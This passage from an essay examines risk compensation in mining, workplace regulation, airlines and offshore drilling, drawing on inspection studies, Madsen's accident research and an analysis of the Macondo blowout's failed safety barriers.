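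Defects and compensation can also combine. Owners who sent crews back for the pillars with Davy lamps may have taken more risk than they intended, like the company in Trammell's model that overestimates its safety. The 1835 committee regretted that Davy had given some warnings about the lamp to friends but had not made them more public. In 1868, 60 percent of the safety lamps in Britain were still of Davy's type. According to the Science Museum Group's *Safety lamp*, a royal commission of 1879–86 was still stressing that the older models were unsafe.

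### Viscusi's argument about workplace rules

Mine owners chose how to use the lamp with little interference, because Parliament did not set up a system of mine inspection until 1850. Modern employers face detailed rules. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began work in the early 1970s and soon issued more than 4,000 general standards. Its handrail rule, for example, fixed the height of the rail and the spacing of its brackets.

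The economist Kip Viscusi argued early on, in *The Impact of Occupational Safety and Health Regulation* (1979), that such rules could lead workers to offset some of the benefit. In his theory, the prospect of fines leads a firm to invest more in safe working conditions, and workers then take fewer precautions of their own. For example, stopping a machine before clearing a jam takes time, and a worker gains less from doing so once a guard covers the blade. The reasoning resembles Peltzman's account of drivers.

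Viscusi concluded that low and moderate penalties would still make work safer overall, while very severe ones might make it more dangerous. An offset share above 100 percent is therefore possible in theory. A firm could also offset some of the benefit itself if it paid for new machine guards by cutting precautions the rules don't cover, such as training.

Riskier behavior can offset more of a safety gain where safety depends mainly on how people work. Viscusi (1986), in *The Structure and Enforcement of Job Safety Regulation*, cites an OSHA analysis of deaths in oil and gas drilling. Equipment and facilities accounted for only one sixth of the deaths, and workers' poor operating procedures for over half. On those figures, rules that eliminated every death from equipment and facilities would save no lives overall if deaths from poor procedures rose by a third.

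Viscusi's 1979 study also found no statistically significant effect of OSHA on injury rates from 1972 to 1975. Viscusi judged OSHA's penalties too low to give firms an effective reason to change. If firms didn't change, workers had no new protection to respond to, so the result doesn't prove that workers offset the benefit.

### Inspections chosen at random

In testimony to Congress in 2012, David Levine, a business professor at Berkeley, explained why it is hard to test whether inspections work. Inspectors often visit after an accident, so inspected workplaces tend to look dangerous. Injuries usually fall after a spike anyway, which makes the visit look effective. Inspectors also demand better records, so a plant can record more injuries without having become more dangerous. In the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, the injury rates reported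 by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

California offered a way around these problems because its state regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that had not been chosen. All were single-site firms with at least ten employees. The researchers matched each inspected firm with one in the same industry and region, choosing the closest in size if there were several. They then compared how the two groups changed over time, measuring injuries by workers' compensation claims because an inspection gives firms no new reason to record claims differently.

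Inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than they would otherwise have had, and their total injury costs fell by 26 percent. The decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. If both estimates are right, the average cost per injury also fell by about 18 percent, so there is no sign that firms had exchanged minor injuries for serious ones.

The business results bear directly on compensation. A firm that used its safety gain to produce more should have higher sales or more employees.

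| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

None of these effects is statistically distinguishable from zero. Inspections did not drive firms out of business either, as 4.4 percent of inspected firms failed to survive until 2006, compared with 5.6 percent of the others. Inspected firms therefore did not become safer by doing much less work, and there is no clear sign that they expanded. However, the estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a meaningful increase.

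The study's comparison group was not random, although Levine described the study to Congress as a randomized trial. According to the US Department of Labor's review, the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator had drawn its names, so they built a comparison group from uninspected firms. That group may have included a few that the regulator had picked but inspectors never visited. The department rated the causal evidence as moderate and noted that the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

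The same three researchers later studied a federal program that used a real lottery to choose workplaces for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. In the analysis the researchers specified in advance, being chosen for inspection led to 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, over the year of the inspection and the next three years. Among workplaces that inspectors visited, the reduction was 4 percent. These results narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the study again found no significant effect on business outcomes.

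The published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a larger effect, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. The estimate is probably larger partly because it covers a longer period and partly because the earlier summary did not correct for inspections in the comparison group. Within three years, inspectors had visited 24 percent of the workplaces that lost the lottery, which would make inspections look less effective than they were. The article also estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

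Inspections can have a benefit of 4 to 9 percent at inspected workplaces and still have only a small effect nationally. In *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health*, Leeth (2012) concludes that OSHA was not the main reason American workplaces became safer over its first forty years, and gives more weight to better safety technology, changes in the kinds of work people do, and other incentives for employers.

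### Why inspected firms had less to offset

The inspection studies rule out a complete offset, at least on average, but they don't measure a partial one, because nobody estimated how far injuries would have fallen if workers had stayed as careful as before. If the repairs that inspectors demanded would have prevented 15 percent of injuries and the actual fall was 9 percent, workers would have offset 40 percent of the gain, which would fit the partial offset that Viscusi's theory predicts. The share could equally be negative, meaning that workers became more careful. Levine suggests that an inspection may work by getting a violation fixed, giving the firm information or making people more aware of danger, and greater awareness should lead them to take more care.

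Even so, an inspected factory has reasons to compensate less than a colliery with new lamps. The lamp let owners mine coal they already wanted but could not safely reach. A saw guard rarely helps a furniture maker sell more tables, and if demand limits its output, the factory has little reason to respond to a lower injury rate by producing more. An inspector can also return and fine the firm for going back to its old habits.

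The California firms were also small, averaging 34 employees. Few firms of that size have planners looking for unused safety margins, so the results may not carry over to larger organizations. The federal workplaces were probably bigger, since 2.4 fewer serious injuries amounted to a 9 percent reduction, which implies that each would otherwise have had about 27 over five years. But they too were mostly factories, warehouses and nursing homes, where an inspection seldom makes a new line of business possible.

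In 1851 the Belgian government made the Mueseler lamp compulsory in the country's mines. The lamp gave more light than earlier models and stayed lit in a slight breeze. Owners kept digging deeper, and the average depth near Mons increased from 361 meters in 1856 to 437 meters ten years later. But the risk of a fatal accident fell by at least half between 1850 and 1900, and Murray and Silvestre cite a historian who attributes much of the decline to the Mueseler lamp. Belgian engineers were also building much better ventilation fans in those decades, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the lamp.

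## Airlines and mines after accidents

The mine owners who sent crews back for the pillars were responding to a safer lamp. If firms aim for a target level of risk, as risk homeostasis supposes drivers do, they should also become more careful after a disaster and relax after several years without an accident. Researchers have looked for this pattern in airlines, coal mines and drug companies.

### Aspiration levels

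Performance feedback theory, from management research, describes organizations as working a little like Gerald Wilde's thermostat. Managers compare a result, such as the year's profit or accident rate, with an aspiration level, the performance they treat as good enough. As Greve (2023) explains in *Structuring the situation*, they set this level by looking at their organization's past results and those of similar organizations. If a result falls short, they search for changes, starting close to the problem, and stop at the first one that looks good enough. They see no reason to search when the result is above the aspiration level.

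Greve counts well over 200 studies of the theory, most of them about profit. Fewer concern safety, but some of those found that accidents led firms to improve it. Firms don't always search harder when they fall short of a target. *Unfinished business* cites studies in which they searched less, perhaps because managers interpreted poor results flatteringly or shifted their attention from the target to survival.

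After a bad year, an airline with an aspiration level for accidents would take more care, as would a driver with a target risk. After a good year, the driver speeds up until the risk is back on target, while the airline just stops looking for safety improvements. The airline takes more risk only if it has another reason to, usually profit. It has separate aspiration levels for profit and safety, so it can be comfortable about one and worried about the other, and the two compete for the same money and attention.

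A firm's aspiration level also shifts with its recent results. Suppose an airline has 10 incidents per 100,000 flights and treats that as good enough. New equipment cuts the rate to 6, and each year managers move the aspiration level halfway toward the latest result, to 8, then 7, then 6.5. At first the rate could rise by 4 before managers saw a problem, but three years later it could rise by only 0.5. Such a firm might offset most of the safety gain if it took more risk immediately, but little of it if it was slow to decide.

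*Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes* (Dahlin and Baum, 2007) examines the accident costs of large US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was far from its aspiration level, it learned less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. This was true whether the railroad was doing better or worse than it aspired to, which fits poorly with the idea that a firm stops learning once it is safe enough.

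### Which airlines change their fleets after a crash

Gaba and Greve (2019), in *Safe or Profitable*, found that poorer airlines were more likely than richer ones to replace aircraft models with poor safety records, even though doing so often means selling at a discount and buying at a premium. They combined fleet records with the accident records of airlines around the world, counting only accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly.

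INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that after such an accident, airlines with above-average safety records increased their aircraft sales by 55 percent if their profits were low and by 29 percent if their profits were high. Among airlines with below-average safety records, the less profitable ones were 50 percent more likely to sell. They were also more willing to sell when press coverage of their aircraft was at its worst.

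Gaba and Greve attribute this to fear for the firm's survival. A profitable airline can probably survive a scandal, but one that is already struggling may not. If airlines had a fixed target for risk, profits would affect their response to a crash only by limiting what they could afford, but the less profitable airlines responded more strongly.

The less profitable airlines were not necessarily safer. INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones* notes good evidence that an airline's safety record gets worse when its margins are low. Greve suggests that executives, who choose the aircraft, understand what a crash would do to the company, while managers further down cut costs without seeing all the safety consequences. Executives may even buy safer planes because they suspect this is happening. That would be the reverse of risk compensation, since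 they would be adding safety in one place because the firm had lost it in another. If an airline sells a plane and another airline flies it, the seller has reduced its own risk but not necessarily the industry's.

In 2019, after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, Gaba and Greve applied their result to the plane's customers and expected few cancellations, because the biggest buyers were profitable budget airlines such as Southwest, which had just finished its 46th profitable year in a row. Profitability is only a loose test, however, since an airline can make a profit every year and still fall short of its own aspiration level.

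### Accidents near a profit target

Peter Madsen, a management professor at Brigham Young University, studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. He found that they were most likely to have an accident when their profits were close to their goal, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*. An accident was 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that profits were above or below the goal. If the effect compounds, an airline 30 percent away from its goal would be about 20 percent less likely to have an accident than one at its goal.

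The data included 915 accidents, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents. Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a target, but argues that people unknowingly take risks to achieve goals. Airlines far from their goal have little reason to take such risks, because they are either unlikely to reach it or already well above it.

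A peak in accidents near the profit goal could also explain why some earlier studies found that safety improved with profits and others found that it declined. A straight line fitted to airlines mostly below their goals will show accidents rising with profits, while one fitted to airlines mostly above their goals will show accidents falling. Madsen's result is harder to reconcile with the evidence that thin margins make airlines less safe. But Madsen compared airlines with their own recent past, so an airline with permanently thin margins could be right at its goal, where accidents peak.

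*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found a similar peak across American industries by combining OSHA's injury records with company accounts and stock analysts' profit forecasts. Firms that met or just beat the forecasts had more injuries than firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. The difference was roughly 12 percent, according to the authors' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

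At the firms that only just succeeded, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and where each employee produced more. The link was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more, and at firms with many government contracts. Managers in these settings had the most reason to think about injuries, so the link is less likely to be a coincidence.

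Both studies suggest that firms are most likely to use up a safety margin when that would let them meet a target. A firm slightly short of its profit goal might therefore be the most likely to offset a new safety measure. Neither study tested this, because the firms took more risk without first becoming safer.

### Coal mines after a disaster

A disaster at one coal mine can change how managers at nearby mines think about accidents without damaging those mines. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) uses this effect to study underground mines in 17 states from 2000 to 2012. Five disasters in that period each killed at least five people. The worst, at Upper Big Branch in West Virginia in 2010, killed 29. The researchers excluded those five mines and used 24,035 quarterly records to estimate how other mines in the same state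 changed after a disaster.

In the second year after a disaster, these mines produced 11 percent less coal per hour of work. Accidents that caused neither death nor permanent disability fell by 18 percent per hour. Deaths per hour fell by 80 percent, but that estimate is less reliable because death rates had also been unusually low in some of the quarters before the disaster. The state's coal industry employed about 280 more managers, an increase of more than 40 percent, which suggests that the mines added supervision rather than just telling miners to slow down. Federal inspectors didn't visit them more often, so the extra care probably came from fear of penalties and public anger, or from a new sense of the danger.

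The extra safety was expensive. The researchers valued the avoided deaths and injuries at $1.93 per hour worked and the lost productivity at $4.84. By that estimate, a mine could gain about $2.50 of output for each dollar's worth of safety it gave up, which would be a strong incentive to use up any safety gain. But the mines did not clearly do so. After two years their accident rates were no longer detectably lower, but weak evidence suggests that productivity was still down. If the mines had relaxed safety to produce more, output per hour should have recovered.

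Madsen's *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009) studied how a mine changes after its own accidents. BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster* reports the results, which cover 938 fatal accidents between 1983 and 2006. After a fatal accident, another at the same mine was about 85 percent less likely over the next two years. The effect faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident made a fatal one only 7 percent less likely, and the effect lasted a year.

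Gowrisankaran and colleagues found a much weaker response. In their later data, inspections rose by 31 percent in the first year after a death at a mine and minor accidents fell by 14 percent in the second, but deaths and other severe accidents did not change significantly. Deaths at any one mine are so rare that neither study can estimate the change in them precisely.

That rarity is also a problem for the idea of a target risk. By Madsen's figures, a typical mine has a fatal accident once every 250 years, which is too rarely for it to hold its risk of death steady by reacting to deaths. It would have to react to minor accidents instead, and Madsen found only a small and brief response to those.

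### Why caution fades

If a mine returns to its old accident rate after five years, the cause could be either a target level of risk or forgetting. Madsen points out that 37 percent of mine employees leave each year. If everyone is equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of those who worked at a mine during a fatal accident are still there five years later. Their replacements may take more risk without knowing that people there were once more careful.

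Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that organizations swing back and forth between safety and other goals, an idea they tested on drug companies. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons or having to add a prominent warning to its label. These companies then applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials, but these changes faded over time.

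Trials and articles measure how much safety work a company does, not how safe its drugs are. Some of the extra testing may have been needed to investigate a particular drug, and the company could sensibly stop once it had an answer. Polidoro says no company in the sample managed to focus on safety and excel at its other goals at the same time. That may not be true of other industries. Gowrisankaran and colleagues cite a study by Catherine Hausman in which American nuclear plants became both safer and more efficient after electricity markets were restructured.

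One proposed cause of the drift resembles risk compensation. According to *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* in Becker's Hospital Review, Polidoro argues that a company relaxes because its early success in preventing a repeat of its error gives it a false sense of security. A company that took more risk because it had fixed the problem would be compensating. But the drift could equally come from investor pressure, a reorganization or new executives, and the drug data don't separate these causes.

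### From accidents to safety improvements

None of these studies followed firms after new equipment had made them safer, so they don't measure an offset share. They do show that firms change how much safety they buy, and the economic model used by Gowrisankaran and colleagues makes it possible to work out what this implies for a safety device. In the model, each hour of production work costs a mine, on top of the miner's own wage,

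(cost of an accident × accidents per hour) + (wage × hours of safety work)

A disaster nearby raises the cost of an accident to a mine, for example through heavier penalties, so the mine pays for more safety work and has fewer accidents. A new device that halves the number of accidents at any given level of safety work has the same effect on the mine's expected accident costs as halving the cost of each accident. A mine that adds safety staff when accidents become more expensive should therefore cut some staff when a device makes accidents rarer, offsetting part of the device's safety gain.

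The share of a safety gain that the mine offsets depends on how sensitive the mine is to the cost of accidents. Let *e* be the percentage by which accidents fall when their cost rises by 1 percent. For a small gain, this share is about *e*. The table applies this to the 18 percent fall in minor accidents, assuming *e* stays constant.

| If the disaster raised the cost of an accident by | *e* | Fall in accidents from a device that should halve them | Offset share |
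|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.89 | 7% | 85% |
| 50% | 0.49 | 30% | 40% |
| 100% | 0.29 | 39% | 22% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Gowrisankaran and colleagues designed their method so that it doesn't require an estimate of how much a disaster raises the cost of accidents, and their results are compatible with a small offset or a nearly complete one. In the first row, the mine's owner would appear to have a target for risk while only minimizing costs. The table also leaves out exposure. A device that makes mining cheaper gives the owner a reason to mine more coal, which would increase the offset in total accidents.

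## Offshore drilling and the Macondo blowout

When a mine gets a better safety device, its managers may cut back on safety staff. Oil companies face a similar temptation with deepwater wells, because a strong barrier against accidents makes the others look less necessary. Each well has several barriers in sequence, an arrangement engineers call defense in depth, so an accident requires all of them to fail. On April 20, 2010, all the barriers failed at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil and gas rushed up to the drilling rig, Deepwater Horizon, and exploded. The blowout (an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas) killed 11 people and spilled about 5 million barrels of oil.

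### The barriers and how they failed

The main account of that day is *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of the report that the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling made to the US president. BP held the lease and designed the well, Transocean supplied the rig and most of its crew, and Halliburton pumped the cement.

While a crew drills, a column of heavy mud in the well holds back the oil and gas. If the mud is too light, oil and gas enter the well, which drillers call a kick. If it is too heavy, it cracks the rock and leaks away. At Macondo the mud cracked the rock on April 9. BP's engineers concluded they had "run out of drilling margin" and stopped at 18,360 feet instead of the planned 20,200.

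By April 20 the Deepwater Horizon was getting ready to leave so a smaller, cheaper rig could finish the well later. Before leaving, the crew had to replace much of the mud with seawater, which is far lighter. This would lower the pressure at the bottom of the well by about 2,350 pounds per square inch (psi), so the cement there would have to hold back the oil and gas.

Halliburton pumped cement down the steel pipe that lines the well, so it would flow up the outside and seal the gap between pipe and rock. To avoid cracking the rock again, BP used little cement, pumped it slowly, and chose a light mixture full of nitrogen bubbles. It also circulated only about 350 barrels of mud beforehand, although fully cleaning the well required 2,760. BP fitted six centralizers, which keep the pipe in the middle of the hole, although Halliburton's computer model had shown that more would give a better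 seal. Halliburton's laboratory had found the cement unstable in three tests. A fourth test went better, but may not have finished before the pumping began.

As much mud came out of the well as went in, so BP's team concluded that no cement had leaked into the rock and called the job a success. The cement could still have been unstable or left gaps in the seal, but BP sent home the technicians who were waiting on the rig to check it with acoustic instruments.

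The remaining check on the cement was the negative-pressure test. The crew lowers the pressure in the well to zero and watches whether it rises again, which would mean oil or gas is leaking in. The crew released the pressure three times, and each time it rose again, finally to 1,400 psi. According to witnesses, a Transocean supervisor blamed a "bladder effect", in which mud higher up pressed on a rubber seal. The crew then repeated the test on another pipe, which showed no pressure or flow for 30 minutes. Both pipes led to the same place and should have given the same reading, but the first still stood at 1,400 psi. BP's supervisors and the crew accepted the zero reading and declared the test a success at 8 p.m.

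The crew could still have caught the leak by comparing the fluid leaving the well with the fluid going in. But after 9:08 the crew sent the returning fluid overboard, bypassing the tanks and at least one of the flow meters. While the pumps were off for six minutes, the pressure rose by about 250 psi, and apparently nobody noticed. At about 9:30 the driller noticed an odd pressure difference, but the crew neither checked for flow nor closed the well. Mud spewed onto the rig floor about ten minutes later, and the first explosion came at 9:49.

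The last barrier was the blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of valves on the seabed. The crew closed two of the valves, but gas had already passed them. The preventer also had a blind shear ram, a pair of blades meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well if all else failed. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) later concluded that closing the valves had created a large pressure difference between the inside and outside of the pipe. The pipe buckled and bent out of the blades' effective reach. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB reports unrecognized pipe buckling added to Macondo oil spill* says the board also found two cases of faulty wiring and two failed backup batteries in the controls for the blades.

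### Hopkins on defense in depth

Suppose, for illustration, that the cement, the pressure test and the flow monitoring each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in 1,000 wells, as with Sagan's jet engines. But suppose everyone is so confident in the cement that, when it fails, the test and the monitoring each miss the problem half the time. All three then fail once in 40 wells, or 25 times as often.

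The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues in *Disastrous Decisions* (2012) that something like this happened at Macondo, because the people at each barrier relied on the others. Howard Duhon, reviewing the book for the Society of Petroleum Engineers, explains that BP's engineers saw a bad cement job as an economic risk because they believed that later checks would reveal it and that they could then repair it safely. Duhon writes that one might say they "intentionally weakened one barrier" because they trusted the rest.

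The people responsible for the later checks, in turn, trusted the cement. *Safety barriers* (Størseth, Hauge and Tinmannsvik, 2014) goes through Hopkins's analysis one barrier at a time. In their decision chart, BP's engineers treated the pressure test as a step to complete, apparently assuming that the well would pass. When the well failed, the crew looked for an explanation that would let it pass. By the evening the drillers had twice heard that the well was sound, and they considered the job over. To save time, they pumped mud straight to a supply vessel instead of into the tank where they could measure it. They ignored the complaints of a technician responsible for monitoring the flow.

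The engineers accepted a weaker seal because they were relying on later checks for protection, which resembles risk compensation. The crew checked less when they thought others had already made the well safe, which is closer to crowding out, or to Sagan's social shirking. Each habit makes the other more dangerous, because accepting a weaker seal is reasonable only if the people testing the cement are ready to find it faulty.

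An email from Brett Cocales, a BP engineer, gives some direct support for Hopkins's view of the engineers. On April 16 he wrote to a colleague who thought extra centralizers unnecessary. Cocales disagreed, but added "who cares, it's done, end of story" and that they would "probably be fine". He would rather have to repair the cement than get the pipe stuck on the way down, which makes sense only if someone would discover that the cement needed repair. However, he did not mention the pressure test or the blowout preventer, and he was also weighing a real danger that the extra parts would catch on other equipment.

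The evidence about the crew is weaker, because some of the men who made the decisions died that night. The failed test also has a simpler explanation. According to the commission, neither BP nor Transocean had a procedure for running or interpreting it, and neither had formally trained its people to do so. A crew that didn't understand the readings could have passed a leaking well even if it didn't trust the cement.

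### Bennear's economic version

The economist Lori Bennear reaches a similar conclusion in Duke University's *Beyond Belts and Suspenders* without assuming anyone was confused. Before 2010, American rules for offshore drilling required highly redundant safety systems. A manager who wants to maximize profit compares the cost of following the safety plan, such as a day spent waiting for a second opinion, with the expected cost of skipping it. A single shortcut rarely causes an accident, and the added risk looks close to zero if another system will probably catch the mistake, but accidents happen when everyone reasons this way.

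In an invented example, a shortcut saves $100,000 but goes wrong once in 1,000 uses, and a failure could cause a $5 billion disaster. The shortcut's expected cost depends on how often a backup system catches the failure.

| Failures the backup catches | Expected loss from the shortcut | Saving minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (no backup) | $5,000,000 | −$4,900,000 |
| 90% | $500,000 | −$400,000 |
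| 98% | $100,000 | $0 |
| 99% | $50,000 | +$50,000 |

No sensible manager would take the shortcut without a backup, but it saves money on average if the backup catches 99 percent of failures. If other people's shortcuts, such as skipping the backup's maintenance, have already reduced that rate to 90 percent, the expected loss is $500,000 and the shortcut is no longer worth taking. A manager who still believes the rate is 99 percent will take it anyway.

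The same numbers show how much of the backup's benefit the shortcuts cancel. Suppose every well also has a fault that nobody can prevent, and that without a backup this fault would cause a disaster in one of every 1,000 wells. The backup should cut this to one in 100,000.

| Shortcuts per well | Failures the backup catches | Disasters | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 in 100,000 wells | 0% |
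| 1 | 99% | 1 in 50,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 99% | 1 in 9,100 | 10% |
| 10 | 90% | 1 in 900 | 110% |

Ten shortcuts cancel only a tenth of the benefit as long as the backup stays sound. Once the backup's reliability has fallen to 90 percent, the wells are slightly more dangerous than they were with no backup and no shortcuts. A company can therefore tolerate a lot of ordinary corner-cutting if it protects the backup, which requires knowing its condition.

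The commission's chapter *Changing Business as Usual* describes decision-making on the Macondo rig as so compartmentalized that people made critical choices without realizing how much depended on them. The blowout preventer was especially hard to judge because, according to the National Academies' *Industry Management of Offshore Drilling* (2012), companies rarely if ever tested one in the field as a complete system. They tested the components and assumed that the whole would work.

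### Cost, regulation and liability

Pressure to save time and money is the most familiar explanation for the blowout. Størseth and colleagues report that by April 20 the well was 38 days late and an estimated $58 million over budget. ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation* quotes the commission's finding that many of the decisions that added risk "clearly saved those companies significant time (and money)", whether or not that was their purpose. BP also had a record of cutting costs at dangerous sites. It had targeted budget cuts of 25 percent at its Texas City refinery in 1999 and again in 2005, the year an explosion there killed 15 people.

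Cost pressure and reliance on backups are compatible explanations, because pressure gives people a reason to take a shortcut and a backup lets them believe it is safe. In the invented example, if delays raised the value of the shortcut from $100,000 to $1 million, it would pay even with the 90 percent backup. But cost does not explain every decision. BP pumped less cement, and pumped it slowly, mainly to protect the rock. John Guide, who led BP's well team, objected to the extra centralizers partly because installing them would take ten hours and partly because he feared pieces would come off in the well.

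Weak regulation helps explain why nobody stopped the companies. Federal rules did not require a negative-pressure test or define what counted as passing one. BP planned for the cement to reach 500 feet above the highest layer of oil or gas, which met the federal minimum but was half of what BP's own guidelines specified. The National Academies found that regulators had not kept up with the technology of deepwater drilling. Stricter rules might have prevented this blowout, but their absence does not explain why experienced engineers thought the plan was safe.

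Limited liability could also have created moral hazard. The law capped an operator's liability for damages at $75 million, with a government fund to cover more. *Deepwater Drilling* (Cohen, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2011) argues that companies did not bear the full social cost of a spill. It proposes setting the cap for each well at the cost of the worst possible spill and requiring insurance up to that amount. A higher cap alone might do little to change the behavior of small firms, which would declare bankruptcy after a large spill. In the example, a firm that could lose no more than $500 million would gain from the shortcut even if the backup worked only 90 percent of the time, because its expected loss would be only $50,000.

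BP was too large to escape in that way. Its costs and liabilities had reached $65.8 billion by the end of 2017, according to *When All Hell Breaks Loose*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The incentives of BP's employees may have mattered more than those of its shareholders. CSB's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) criticizes BP for setting individual performance goals without measures of process safety (the prevention of explosions, leaks and other major accidents), and Transocean for giving process safety too little weight in bonuses. BP paid close attention to worker injuries, and reported that its rates of injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. Managers would have learned little from that record about the chance of a blowout.

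All of these explanations are probably partly true. Hopkins's and Bennear's arguments best explain why the cement plan seemed acceptable to the people who approved it, but poor training explains the misread pressure test at least as well. Neither Hopkins's nor Bennear's argument can tell us what share of the safety gain was offset at Macondo, because no one can observe how the same engineers would have cemented the same well without a blowout preventer or a pressure test. Both barriers were also standard by 2010, so the case shows people relying on existing protection rather than changing their behavior after receiving more.

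### The move into deeper water

A change in behavior is easier to see over the industry's longer history. The American Geosciences Institute's *Technological and environmental challenges in increasingly deep water* notes that better technology has allowed companies to drill in water more than 10,000 feet deep and more than 100 miles from shore. Some of this technology is safety equipment, such as seabed blowout preventers. If companies would not have drilled in deep water without this equipment, they used it to reach oil and gas that had been too dangerous to extract, much as coal owners used the miner's lamp to reach coal.

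Deeper water seems to bring more accidents. Muehlenbachs, Cohen and Gerarden (2013), in *The impact of water depth on safety and environmental performance*, studied production platforms in the Gulf of Mexico from 1996 to 2010, when companies were moving into much deeper water. Platforms in deeper water were more likely to report incidents such as blowouts, injuries and oil spills, even after the researchers allowed for a platform's age, output and number of wells.

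The study covers platforms that produce oil, whereas the Deepwater Horizon was drilling an exploratory well, and its incident counts include injuries as well as blowouts. A correlation between depth and incidents also doesn't show why companies moved into deeper water. They needed better ways to find oil, keep rigs in position and pump from great depths, and those technologies would have led them to move there even if safety equipment had not improved.

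Depth may not be the best measure of danger either. Bud's Offshore Energy's *Deep water is not the problem* (2010), written three months after the blowout, lists depth as one of many considerations, along with abnormal pressure, shallow gas, ice and storms. Deepwater wells also tend to be farther from shore, which reduces the environmental risk, other things being equal. In 2013, a gas well off Louisiana blew out under the rig Hercules 265, whose blowout preventer was on the rig rather than the seabed. The crew activated the preventer's rams and the flow subsided, but it then returned stronger. An analysis for the well's operator found that sand in the gas had cut holes in the preventer. All 44 people on board escaped.

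### The reforms after 2010

The American government and the oil industry added a great deal of protection after Macondo. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) describes the main reforms:

- The government created the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), a regulator with no responsibility for raising revenue from oil. Congress later gave it money to nearly double the number of inspectors in the Gulf.
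- Operators must run a safety and environmental management system, a formal program for identifying and controlling hazards, and pay independent auditors to check it.
- A 2016 rule tightened the requirements for well design and blowout preventers, and required operators to keep a minimum safety margin while drilling.
- Two industry organizations built equipment that can cap a blown-out well at pressures of up to 20,000 psi. After Macondo, engineers had needed weeks to cap the well.
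- The industry's main trade association adopted or updated more than 250 safety standards.

The government adopted only some of the investigators' proposals. The commission wanted a version of the North Sea's "safety case", in which, before starting a particular operation, a company must show the regulator how it will control the hazards. BSEE chose management systems instead. It can impose them only on operators, although contractors do at least 80 percent of offshore work. Communication between operator and contractor had failed at Macondo, where Halliburton did not give BP all its cement test results and BP did not tell Halliburton how many centralizers it had used.

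Bennear doubted that management systems would change how managers decide whether to take a shortcut. The systems might make a company care more about safety, or they might only produce a document that nobody reads. They could even make matters worse by becoming "another set of suspenders", in her phrase, and convincing each manager that everyone else was being careful. By the third round of audits, ten years after Macondo, operators were making better use of the systems, but some companies were much more committed than others. These audits can't show whether Bennear's worry was justified, because a company could run an excellent system and still let managers take risks because they expect the backups to work.

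In 2019 BSEE relaxed parts of its 2016 rule, making it easier for operators to get exceptions from the fixed drilling margin and from remote monitoring. The National Academies describe this as removing unnecessary requirements while keeping the important ones. Critics whom the Project On Government Oversight interviewed before the revision was final expected it to weaken several barriers at once. The revision would have been a form of risk compensation by a government if officials had made it because wells had become safer. But the administration's stated aims were to produce more energy and reduce the burden on companies, and it might have pursued them even if wells had not become safer.

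### What happened to risk

The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) examined whether a catastrophe had become less likely. The committee found too little data to quantify the risk before or after Macondo, so it relied on its members' experience to rate how well the industry managed 15 elements of risk on a five-level scale. Most companies were approaching the middle level on most elements, which the committee judged a considerable improvement. This is evidence that companies manage hazards better, but they could also have used this improvement to take on more difficult work.

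Incident data are less encouraging. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) reproduces BSEE's figures for American waters. Crews lost control of a well nine times in 2013, not at all in the 2017 fiscal year, and four times in 2021. But the rate per hour of drilling and other well work was almost twice as high in 2021 as in 2013, which means the hours worked must have fallen by roughly three quarters. The drop in incidents therefore came from doing less work and should not be credited to the reforms.

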